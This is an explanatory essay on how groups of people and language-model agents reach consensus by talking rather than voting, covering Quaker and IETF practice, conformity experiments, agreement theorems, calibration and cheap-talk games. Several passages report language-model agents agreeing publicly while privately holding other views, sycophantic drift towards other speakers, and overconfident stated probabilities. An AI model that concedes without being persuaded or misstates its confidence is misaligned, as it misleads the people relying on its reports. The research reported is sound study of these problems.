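# Consensus by conversation, without voting, among language-model agents and people

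## What it means to agree by talking instead of voting

In consensus by conversation, the members of a group settle a question by talking until they all agree, without resorting to a vote if they still disagree. Some religious and engineering bodies have worked this way for decades, and the Quakers for over three hundred years. More recently, researchers have tried it with groups of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes with people in the group as well. Whether such a group can reach consensus depends a good deal on what counts as agreement, and people use the word in several ways.

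### Agents and the debate loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run with its own instructions and memory that exchanges messages with other agents. Several agents can run on the same model. They then differ only in their instructions (one may play a chemist, another a lawyer) and in what each has read so far.

The usual way to make agents discuss something is multi-agent debate. Each agent answers the question, reads the others' answers, and then answers again, keeping its view or revising it. A round is complete when every agent has had a turn, and a debate runs for several rounds. Despite the name, the agents usually have no side to defend. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly typical set-up. Three agents, all on the same Llama 3 model and each with an expert persona generated to suit the task, talked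 for up to five rounds in the main experiments. Each agent had access to messages from at most two rounds back, so by the fourth round it could have lost an argument from the first while the agents were still repeating the conclusion that argument had led to.

### Votes, consensus and consent

A vote uses a fixed rule to turn individual choices into a group choice, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. If five people vote three to two for a red carpet, the group has chosen red, but the two who wanted blue still want blue. Everyone can see that they disagree, which is an advantage of voting that its critics tend to overlook.

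The weakest form of consensus is stated consensus, in which all members say the same thing in the discussion. Anyone can check this by reading the transcript. Members may not believe what they say, and one way to find out is to collect a private answer from each, which the others cannot see. If the private answers also match, the group has a privately held consensus. In a genuine consensus, all members state the same view, hold it in private, and came to it through the reasons and evidence they exchanged. The last condition is the hardest to check because it depends on how they reached agreement.

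Consent means that nobody blocks the proposal, even if some would have preferred another. A person who says "not my first choice, but I can live with it" has consented while being honest about their own view. Consent suits decisions about what to do, such as whether to buy a red carpet. It fits questions of fact less well, since it is odd to "live with" the claim that a bridge will hold.

### How a conversation ends

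Any discussion needs a stopping rule, which determines when the conversation is over and what its result is. It also needs a fallback in case the parties never agree, such as postponing the matter, leaving things as they are, or letting somebody decide. How far a process avoids voting depends on both choices. For example, if the fallback is a majority vote, the larger side can wait for the vote instead of trying to reach agreement.

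The strictest stopping rule is to continue until everyone says the same thing, but then one stubborn member can hold up the rest indefinitely. A group can instead stop when nobody objects, though it then has to guess what silence means, or it can let a facilitator decide. It can also count statements of agreement, which differs little from voting. In the "consensus" protocols of Kaesberg and colleagues, each agent indicates whether it agrees with the previous message, and the debate ends once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agree, depending on the protocol. With the threshold at one half, this is close to holding a majority vote after every round. In the simulated consensus game in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents vote on whether to stop rather than on the answer, and the game ends when two thirds vote to stop.

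Two human institutions refuse to count heads at all, and both have written down how they manage. Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs* describes business meetings that are also meetings for worship, with a pause after each contribution. A clerk listens, judges when the meeting is growing towards unity, and then drafts a minute, a short written record of the decision. The minute remains a draft until the meeting accepts it, and the meeting, not the clerk, has the last word on whether the text represents "the sense of the meeting". Quakers do not vote because they believe that a vote would emphasise their divisions and get in the way of seeking God's will. (What distinguishes their practice from the secular idea of consensus, they say, is the belief that people can recognise God's will by waiting in silence.)

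When a meeting accepts a minute, some people may well still disagree, but they accept it knowing that the others have heard and considered their view. In the vocabulary above, this is often consent, but it is open consent. The guidance tells clerks that silence does not necessarily mean consent, and asks them to give those who disagreed time to indicate whether they can unite with the minute. If the meeting is not ready, the matter can wait for a later one. The guidance also expresses the hope that "a new way may be discovered which none present had alone perceived", a possibility that a ballot over fixed options cannot offer.

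The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a more practical reason not to vote. It has participants but no members, so nobody could say who would be allowed to vote. It works by "rough consensus", which Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains as a search for unanswered objections. If a chair asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?", people will complain about A, and they may complain even more when asked the same about B. It is better to ask whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. The working group then examines the reasons. It may change the design, convince the objector, or conclude that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. In the last case, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees, and the objector can appeal.

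The chair may not ignore an objection, and the number of people on each side doesn't settle the outcome. Suppose a hundred participants support a protocol and five point out that it will congest the network. If nobody replies to the five, there is no consensus, even a rough one. Now suppose half a dozen experts have answered an objection, and the objector recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it. If the chair asks them for new information and they have none, rough consensus can stand even with a hundred people against it. Resnick admits that this is the most controversial part of the scheme, and a very hard call to make.

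IETF meetings sometimes gauge opinion by asking people to hum for one option or another. The hum is supposed to show the chair where to start the discussion. Resnick complains that many chairs now take the loudest hum as the result, which makes it a vote. He also warns that a poll taken late can discourage the minority from speaking up.

Both institutions rely on a person's judgement instead of a count of votes, and both depend on that person being fair and paying attention. A group of language-model agents also needs a way to determine the outcome. It can use a human chair, another model, or a tally, and the tally is by far the easiest to program.

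### Going along and being convinced

Resnick also describes an objector who still thinks a proposal is deeply flawed but has run out of energy and says "Forget it, do what you want". Resnick calls this capitulation, though a chair might record it as agreement, and says the objection still needs an answer even if nobody wants to press it any more.

Social psychologists have studied this gap since the 1950s under the names of public compliance (going along in what one says) and private acceptance (coming to believe it). Much of the work builds on an experiment that *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes. Seven to nine students sat in a room and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But all the students except one were following the experimenter's instructions, and they gave the same wrong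 answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The remaining student, who spoke near the end, went along with them in 36.8% of those trials.

That figure has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found errors 33% of the time, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. When they asked about political opinions instead of line lengths, the conformity rate was 38%. Conformity means moving towards the others' view because it is theirs. But Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, point out that Asch's subjects dissented about twice for every time they conformed, and that about a quarter never conformed.

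For the study of consensus, the explanations Asch's subjects gave afterwards matter more than how often they yielded. Some who yielded had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others yielded to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, and many suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker but went along anyway. Some dissenters came to believe that the majority was right but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw. So a subject's public answer could differ from their private view whether they yielded or dissented.

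In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard named the two pressures in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Normative influence is influence to conform with the positive expectations of others, as when someone goes along to be a good member or to avoid ridicule. Informational influence is influence to accept what others say as evidence about reality. They then varied Asch's experiment to separate the two. Subjects who sat face to face with three confederates averaged 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Subjects in booths, who pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed choices as lights, averaged 5.92. This is still far more than people make when alone, which suggests that the subjects in booths were treating the lights as evidence.

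More surprisingly, errors rose to 12.47 when the experimenters told subjects in booths that they formed a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Seven of these fifteen subjects mentioned a sense of obligation to the team without being asked. In face-to-face groups, errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67 when subjects wrote down their own answers before hearing the others, even though they knew that nobody would collect the paper.

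According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a real change of opinion. But people can really change their opinion without having an argument for the new one. The subject who decided "I am wrong, they are right" had learned how many people named each line, but nothing new about the lines themselves. This is adoption without reasons, which means coming to hold a view because others repeat it. It is not always foolish, since agreement among several people who judge independently is good evidence. Agreement among three agents running on the same model is much weaker evidence, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

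Studies of language-model groups have adopted this vocabulary. *Silent Dissent* (2026) opens with the line "Convergence is not the same as persuasion" and warns that a count of converted agents mixes those that the debate persuaded with those that merely went along. Sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to, can also lead language models to go along without being persuaded. According to *Believed but Not Said* (2026), most studies that collect private answers find agents agreeing in the discussion while keeping their own view in private. Its own agents, however, when faced with someone who persistently repeated a falsehood, often adopted it privately but rarely endorsed it in public, a position similar to that of Asch's reluctant dissenters.

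### Three agents, two to one

Suppose three agents read a lease and have to say whether the tenant may leave before the year ends. A and B say yes, but C says no because clause 4 requires a full year's notice. With a majority vote, the answer is immediately yes, but C still disagrees and nobody has had to address clause 4.

In a conversation, the other two may persuade C, or C may persuade them by showing that they have misread the lease. All three may agree on an answer that was not on any ballot, such as that the tenant may leave but owes two months' rent. Or they may repeat themselves until the rounds run out and the fallback applies.

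Suppose three agents discuss whether a tenant may leave, and they end in agreement. A has written that clause 9 overrides clause 4, B has repeated the point, and C has replied that clause 9 settles it and the tenant may leave. C's reply has three possible explanations, though the transcript would look equally well reasoned in each case. C may have read clause 9, seen that A was right, and changed its view for that reason, which is persuasion. C may still think that the tenant has to stay, and have agreed because the others plainly wanted to finish. That is concession, which means stating the group's view while privately holding another. Or C may now sincerely believe that the tenant can leave, but only because the other two agents kept saying so, and not because of clause 9.

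The same split swayed some of the people in Asch's experiments, even though nobody argued for an answer. Subjects gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time when they had one opponent and 13.6% of the time when they had two.

Asking C in private would expose a concession, provided that C answers candidly. It would not distinguish persuasion from adoption without reasons, since C would give the same private answer in both cases. To tell those two apart, an experimenter has to show C the two yeses without clause 9, or clause 9 without the two yeses, and see which changes its answer. This is awkward with people, because they can't be made to forget an argument, but an experimenter can restore an agent to its state before the reply and run the conversation again.

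We can ask three questions about any group that tries to settle something by talking. The first is whether it converges, meaning that its members end up saying the same thing before time runs out. The second is whether the result is good. A good answer to a question of fact is true, a good plan works, and a good forecast is, among other things, calibrated, meaning that things given a probability of 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. The third is whether the members believe the view they state. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to either of the others. After a careful discussion, our three agents could all sincerely conclude that clause 9 of the lease overrides clause 4 when the opposite is true. They could also give the tenant the right answer while C privately still thinks it is wrong.

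## Theorems about honest parties who want the same answer

Economists and computer scientists have studied idealised models of agreement by talking since the 1970s. The parties in these models are honest, all want the correct answer, and differ mainly in what each has seen. They end up agreeing, and there are now good estimates of how long this takes. The theorems give weaker guarantees that the answer they agree on is the best one their combined evidence allows.

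### Why Bayesians cannot agree to disagree

The early theorems are about Bayesians. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. When they learn something, they rule out the states that no longer fit and rescale the probabilities of the rest, which gives them a posterior. Two people have a common prior if they would have assigned the same probabilities before either had learned anything.

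In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between Alice and Bob if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Neither person has to know what the other's evidence is, or even what kind it is.

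Aumann described a situation in which neither party can learn anything more from the other's opinion, but not how two people would reach it. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process that leads there. The two parties take turns announcing their current probability, and each updates on the other's announcement. If the number of possible states is finite, the two probabilities become equal after finitely many turns.

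### A worked example

Suppose a server room briefly lost power during one of nine hours, numbered 1 to 9 and all equally likely. A data backup was running in hours 3 and 4, and Alice and Bob want the probability that the power cut interrupted it. Alice's meter shows only whether the cut came in hours 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob's shows only whether it came in hours 1–4, in hours 5–8 or in hour 9. Each knows how the other's meter works but can't see its reading. The cut came in hour 1, so Alice's meter shows 1–3 and Bob's shows 1–4.

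| Turn | Announcement | What the other party can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: 1/3 | Her meter shows 1–3 or 4–6. With 7–9 she would have said 0. |
| 2 | Bob: 1/2 | His meter shows 1–4. With 5–8 he would be down to hours 5 and 6, and would have said 0. |
| 3 | Alice: 1/3 | Her meter shows 1–3. With 4–6 she would now be sure that it was hour 4, and would have said 1. |
| 4 | Bob: 1/3 | They agree. |

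On the third turn Alice repeats her number, and this changes Bob's mind. He learns something from the repetition because hearing his 1/2 might have changed her number. After the second turn both knew both numbers and still disagreed. Aumann's theorem allows this because the two numbers were not common knowledge, as Bob didn't yet know how Alice would respond to his.

Bob has a reason to adopt Alice's view, though from the outside he looks like someone giving way to a person who keeps repeating herself. He has worked out from her numbers what her meter must show, which he can do only because he knows how her meter works and trusts her to update correctly.

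Alice and Bob end at 1/3, the same answer they would get by showing each other their meters, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose instead that each of them tosses a fair coin, looks only at their own, and wants to know whether the two coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree from the start and learn nothing, although they would know the answer if they showed each other their coins.

### How long the conversation takes

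*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that two Bayesians with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with high probability, by exchanging about 1/ε² bits. For agreement within 0.1, that is on the order of 100 bits, or roughly a dozen typed characters. The result contradicts Aaronson's initial conjecture that honest people might go on disagreeing because agreement, though it takes a finite number of turns, could take longer than a lifetime.

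More exactly, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages suffice if the parties accept a probability δ of failing. Each message can be just two bits, enough for something like "high", "medium" or "low", instead of an exact probability.

The bound doesn't depend on how much the parties know. This is surprising because two parties who each hold n bits of data may have to exchange about n bits to approximate a value that depends on all of it. Aaronson's parties can exchange less because they only have to agree with each other, whether or not they are right, and the two people with the coins agreed without any conversation.

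Aaronson also gives an example of how strange these ideal conversations are. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to average 90%, though it may land on 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. If she expected a lower average, she would already have reason to lower her own estimate. Most people would guess that Bob would move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness.

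A harder problem is the amount of computation. If 10,000 bits describe the state of the world, a Bayesian needs a prior over 2^10,000 states. Aaronson showed how parties with limited computing power can imitate Bayesians so well that no referee could tell the difference. The time this takes doesn't grow with the number of bits, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson says the procedure isn't practical.

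### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, require much less of the parties. They imagine a doctor and a predictive model that have different information about each patient. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor can see how the current patient reacts to touch. The two take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other. Then the outcome becomes known, and the next day they discuss another patient.

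The parties need no common prior, but each must satisfy a condition that Collina and colleagues call conversation calibration. Each party's probabilities must be calibrated separately for each round and for each value that the other party has just stated. For example, among all the patients for whom the model said 50% in round 3 and the doctor answered 70% in round 4, about 70% must have the illness.

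In symbols, for every round k and every pair of values v and v′,

Σ (v − yₜ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the days t on which one party said v in round k just after the other had said v′, and yₜ is that day's outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well). A doctor who always drifts towards the model's number would fail this test, and so would one who always discounts it.

The condition involves only the latest message and its reply, so a computer can enforce it. Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure that makes any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it is talking to. A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies the condition automatically, so the theorem also covers the older cases.

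If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then on all but a fraction δ of days they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1/(0.01 × 0.1), or 1,000 rounds. (A round here is a single message, so each side speaks 500 times.)

The proof works by showing that forecasts become more accurate when the parties disagree. Suppose the model's forecast is 50% and the doctor replies with 70%. Because the doctor is conversation-calibrated, 70% of such patients are ill. If we score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, a constant forecast of 50% has an average error of 0.25, while a forecast of 70% has an average error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. The improvement of 0.04 equals the square of their disagreement, 0.2.

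So whenever a reply differs from the previous message by more than ε, the squared error on those patients falls by more than ε². A round with gaps this large on at least a fraction δ of days lowers the average error over all days by at least ε²δ, which is 0.001 with our numbers. The average error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. By the same argument, the final predictions are better on average than either party's first ones, and long conversations improve them more.

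The parties can also recommend actions, such as a treatment or a further test, without stating probabilities. They agree when each judges, by their own forecast, that the other's recommendation is within ε of the best. The bound is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values. It is lower because the proof tracks the benefit of the chosen action, which rises by about ε with each disagreement instead of ε². It also doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes, whereas the bound for exchanging a probability for each of d outcomes is d times larger.

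All of these figures are upper bounds, and Alice and Bob needed only four turns. Still, they are far above the five rounds that Kaesberg and colleagues allowed their three agents. The calibration procedure of Collina and colleagues also needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) past conversations with known outcomes before the guarantee holds, or about a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

### What a recommendation leaves out

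Exchanging only actions takes a tenth of the rounds and simpler messages, but *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows that the parties can lose by it. Here is one of its examples, with a story added. A machine is safe to start unless both of its valves are shut. Alice can see one valve and Bob the other. Both valves are shut 22% of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 26% of the time.

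If Alice's valve is open, she knows that the machine is safe. If her valve is shut, the chance that the machine is safe is 0.26/0.48, or 54%, so she still recommends starting it if she wants to be right as often as possible. Bob reasons in the same way. They always agree to start the machine, and they are wrong 22% of the time. If Alice had said "100%" or "54%" instead of "start it", Bob could have told from her number whether her valve was shut, and together they would never have been wrong.

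The main example, which they call chained parity, shows that talking for longer doesn't cure this. There are three fair coins, each worth +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees the second, b₂. They have to guess whether an answer is 1 or 0, and the probability that it is 1 is

0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the coins are +1, −1 and +1. Given all three coins, the probability is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so the better guess is 0. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her, and she gets 0.70 and says "1". Bob infers that b₁ is +1, calculates 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.55, and also says "1". Alice learns nothing from this, because Bob would have said "1" however his coin had landed. They agree immediately and continue to agree however long they talk.

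If they exchange probabilities, Alice says 0.70 and Bob says 0.55. Alice infers from this that b₂ is −1. She adds her third coin, gets 0.45, and switches to 0. In general, each probability message reveals one more coin, while the action messages only ever reveal the first.

With these weights, the parties who exchange only actions settle on the worse guess whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which is a quarter of the time. The loss is small because the two guesses are almost equally good in those cases (45% against 55%), so over all cases the parties are right 70% of the time instead of 72.5%. The loss can be much larger, as it is with the valves.

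This is consistent with the 100-round bound, which guarantees agreement and a result at least as good as either party's first recommendation. Alice would have been right 70% of the time on her own, and she is still right 70% of the time after the conversation.

But probabilities help only if the listener can trust them. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker who exaggerates or understates, and who also leans towards what the other speaker has just said, as a sycophantic model does. In the coin example, Bob should say 0.55, but suppose these distortions, mostly the pull of Alice's 0.70, lead him to say 0.72. Alice knows that an honest Bob could only say 0.55 or 0.85. She takes him to mean 0.85, concludes that his coin was +1, and ends up at 0.95 instead of the correct 0.45.

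This distortion can be corrected if it is consistent. Given enough past conversations with known outcomes, one can estimate how often the answer was 1 when Bob said 0.72 just after Alice said 0.70, and replace his 0.72 with that frequency. Shi and colleagues prove that this recovers the ideal message in the chained-parity problem, as long as different true beliefs still lead to different reports. Plain overconfidence can be corrected using Bob's number alone, but correcting his lean towards Alice also requires her last message.

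### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues then studied a task in which nobody can write down the ideal message. Two agents must find the one correct path through a six-by-six maze, from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each sees only the half of the cells that the other cannot see. Before every move they exchange messages for four rounds, two from each agent, and a single wrong move ends the attempt.

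The researchers began with small neural networks trained for the task. Networks that exchanged probabilities solved more mazes with each round, while those that exchanged only moves did not improve steadily. In one difficult position, the first network assigned 49% to "right" and 39% to "down". The second network, which received the other half of the maze as input, assigned 89% to "down", and the first then raised its probability for "down", the correct move, to 99%. When the researchers distorted the probabilities, performance got worse from round to round. A correction that used both the current and the previous message restored nearly all of the lost performance.

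The results for language models were more mixed. Shi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4) on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. For three of the four, exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as exchanging moves, or worse, and GPT-4.1-mini gained only slightly. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability based on the previous message. For all four models, the corrected agents solved on average at least twice as many mazes after four rounds as the uncorrected ones.

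The doubling is some evidence that better-calibrated messages help language models collaborate, but the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. In these mazes the correct move is down or right 97% of the time, and a correction can learn that without learning anything about a model's uncertainty. The researchers tested for this with a crude rule that replaces a model's answer with 50% down and 50% right whenever the model favours up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano the crude rule did about as well as the trained correction, so most of the correction's gain probably came from this pattern. For GPT-5 the trained correction was slightly better after several rounds.

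Another way to get a probability from a model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. GPT-4.1-mini's counts were better calibrated than its stated probabilities in the second round. Counting didn't help with GPT-5.4-nano, whose counts were badly overconfident unless all ten answers were the same.

The last experiment bears most directly on consensus by conversation, because each agent received the other's full response in ordinary language instead of four numbers. The two models tested this way, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, solved almost no mazes, even though GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of them when it can see the whole maze. The prompt put the models at a disadvantage by telling them to hurry and limiting how much they could reason. A maze is also hard to describe in prose, and none of the four models is recent. Still, the result shows that an agent can perform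 worse when it receives more information.

### More parties and more questions

Both main results for two parties extend to larger groups. In Aaronson's version, N Bayesians pass messages through a network, and the number of messages they need grows with N and with the square of the longest distance between any two of them. In Collina and colleagues' version, n parties need at most 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. For five parties and our usual values of ε and δ, that is 10,000 messages, or 2,000 from each. Only one party has to be conversation-calibrated towards all the others, and the rest need to be calibrated only towards that one, so a group could give that role to its chair.

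In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers N parties who must agree on M objectives without starting from a common prior. He proves that in some cases they must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however they organise the conversation and however capable they are. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it.

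He also gives a procedure that always succeeds, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. The first term is the number of messages needed to build a common prior by talking. Unlike Aaronson's bound, it depends on the size of the world, and with 20 independent yes-or-no facts, D is already about a million. Going from three parties to six multiplies the second term by 128, partly because the bound assumes the worst possible network, a ring in which messages travel from neighbour to neighbour.

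In Nayebi's analysis, two agents with limited computing power could need more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe, even if they share a prior, discuss a single objective, and only have to come within 0.5 of each other half of the time. This figure assumes that their conversation must be hard to distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians. Calibrated parties don't have to meet that standard, and the figure is a good reason not to aim for it.

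Nayebi concludes that people should choose a short list of values to agree on with AI systems, because encoding all human values would be intractable. By the same arithmetic, a short agenda is better for any group that wants to settle things by talking.

### How far language models meet the assumptions

All of these results assume that the parties report what they believe. They don't cover a party that gains by misleading the others, which game theory treats separately. But a party can also break the assumption without a motive to mislead. If training has made a model inclined to agree, the probability it states is partly a copy of the previous speaker's, and anyone who treats it as new evidence will count the same evidence twice.

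Aumann's proof also relies on assumptions that his theorem doesn't state. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four, including that the parties have common knowledge of which prior they share and that they have common knowledge that each updates on it by Bayes' rule. Bob relied on both when he inferred so much from Alice's second 1/3.

*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, accepts that agents running on the same model approximate a common prior, but treats the step from Aumann's theorem to debate between language models as an unproved assumption. Agents that are more alike agree sooner, but their agreement is weaker evidence because their errors are more correlated. According to *TRACE*, if the errors of n agents have an average correlation of ρ, a majority of them is worth only as much as a majority of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)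 independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents count as 1.5 and ten as 1.8.

The question must also have an answer that eventually becomes known. Calibration compares what people said with what happened, and no later event will show whether a 70% preference for a red carpet was well calibrated. The version in which parties exchange recommended actions is closer to such cases because it concerns what to do. But it assumes a measure of how good each action would be, which is mostly what people arguing about carpets disagree on.

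Researchers have measured calibration many times, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey and empirical study, calls the evidence mixed. Large models can be nearly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, two were better calibrated than the human tester by the overall score, while several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. More reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

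When models are miscalibrated, they are usually overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions from evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

The gap between a model's confidence and its success rate is wider on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It put its chances at 61.7% on average, but the observed success rate was 10.3%. The mean squared error of its estimates was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.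 This is a severe test, partly because the model chose the problems, and anyone who picks the problems they feel most hopeful about tends to pick ones where they have overestimated their chances.

These studies mostly test a model on its own. There is less evidence on conversation calibration, which concerns a model's answers after it hears from someone else. In the maze experiments, the raw probabilities of all four models were clearly miscalibrated in this sense, and the trained correction reduced the error significantly.

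A listener can correct for steady overconfidence fairly easily, given the knowledge that a model is right 82% of the time when it states 98%. No adjustment helps if a model states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to being correct or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models, so in a mixed group of such models, the others would learn mainly which model was speaking from a stated 95%.

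## Game theory of talks between parties who want different things

Alice and Bob could trust each other's numbers because neither would gain if the other was wrong. When the parties want different outcomes, the listener also has to consider what the speaker hopes to achieve. Economists usually study such conversations as cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check. Much of what agents write to each other, and of what people say in meetings, is cheap talk.

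### What a biased expert can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Its best-known case can be illustrated with a roofer and a homeowner. The roofer has inspected the roof and knows what share of the tiles needs replacing. The owner knows only that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After hearing the roofer, she chooses the share to replace. If the true share is θ and she replaces a, her loss is (a − θ)². The roofer wants somewhat more work than the roof needs, so his loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is his bias. Suppose b is 0.1 and both of them know it.

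The roofer can't credibly report the exact percentage of damage. If the owner believed whatever he said, he would report 60% when he found 50%. If she subtracted ten points, he would report 70%, and he could offset any other subtraction the same way.

She can believe the roofer if he is vaguer. Suppose he says only "less than 30%" or "more than 30%", and she replaces the average share in each case, which is 15% or 65%. If he found exactly 30%, he would like her to replace 40%. Since 15% and 65% are equally far from 40%, he doesn't mind which she picks. If he found less damage, he prefers 15%, and if he found more, he prefers 65%, so he has no reason to lie. He could exaggerate only by getting her to replace 50 points more, which is more than he wants.

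With more messages, the roofer has to be indifferent at every cut between one message and the next. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from a game theory course at MIT, that the cuts must then satisfy

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which means that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, each is 0.4 longer. Two intervals fit, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. Three don't, because their lengths would add up to more than 1.2. So at most two messages can carry information. With a bias of 0.01 the roofer could use seven. From a bias of 0.25 there is no room even for two, and his words tell the owner nothing. (The original proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in a corrigendum. The theorem stands.)

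The owner's average loss is 0.083 without advice and 0.031 with the two messages. The roofer's average loss is always 0.01 higher than hers, so her distrust hurts him too. If he could tell her everything and she believed him, his loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.01. Better calibration wouldn't help, since the roofer already knows the exact answer.

### What a longer conversation adds

A second round of talk can help, though only slightly in an example Wolitzky takes from Krishna and Morgan, with the same bias of 0.1. The roofer first says whether the damage is above or below 20%. If it is above, the conversation continues with probability 5/9, decided by a lottery. If it continues, he says whether the damage is above or below 40%.

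Without the lottery, a roofer who found slightly less than 20% would claim more, expecting to say "below 40%" next and get his preferred 30% or so. With the lottery, he risks the conversation ending early, in which case the owner replaces 60%. At odds of 5/9, a roofer who found 20% does equally well on average whether or not he claims more. The lottery lowers the owner's average loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The two can run it themselves by each naming a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, adding the numbers and keeping the last two digits. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't influence the result.

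Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, report that adding a second round makes talk informative at biases up to about 0.35, rather than 0.25. For biases between 0.125 and 0.35, every further round improves the best result within the class of conversations they study. Their proofs cover only this model, which has a uniformly distributed state and squared losses.

At a bias of 0.1, the owner has a much better option than talking. She can let the roofer decide how many tiles to replace, up to 90% of them. He replaces ten percentage points more than she wants unless he reaches the cap, and her average loss is below 0.009. Even a trusted go-between who passes messages selectively couldn't get her average loss below 0.030. But she has to commit in advance not to overrule him, because if he chooses less than the cap, she knows he has chosen too much and will want to reduce it.

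The subject of the conversation also matters. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and only wants to make a sale, and the buyer will take one at most. The buyer learns nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Making this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are. A seller who earned slightly more on one of the goods might always recommend that one.

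### Three jurors with a veto

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) models a group decision with a jury of three. Each juror has a private piece of evidence that points to guilt or innocence and is right with probability p. Two jurors are cautious and would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt. The third is severe and would convict if even one did. The jurors announce their evidence at the same time and then vote, and a conviction requires all three votes.

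Suppose the severe juror's evidence points to innocence. Her announcement matters only if the other two both have evidence of guilt, since otherwise they will acquit anyway. In that case she wants a conviction, so she announces "guilt". If the cautious jurors believed her, they would convict on evidence they consider too weak. They can work this out too, so they have reason to disregard her, and the jury then loses her evidence.

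Coughlan (2000) had already studied straw polls of this kind in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. According to Austen-Smith and Feddersen's summary, jurors with the same preferences can share everything honestly under any voting rule, but no rule guarantees full honesty if their preferences differ and everyone knows how.

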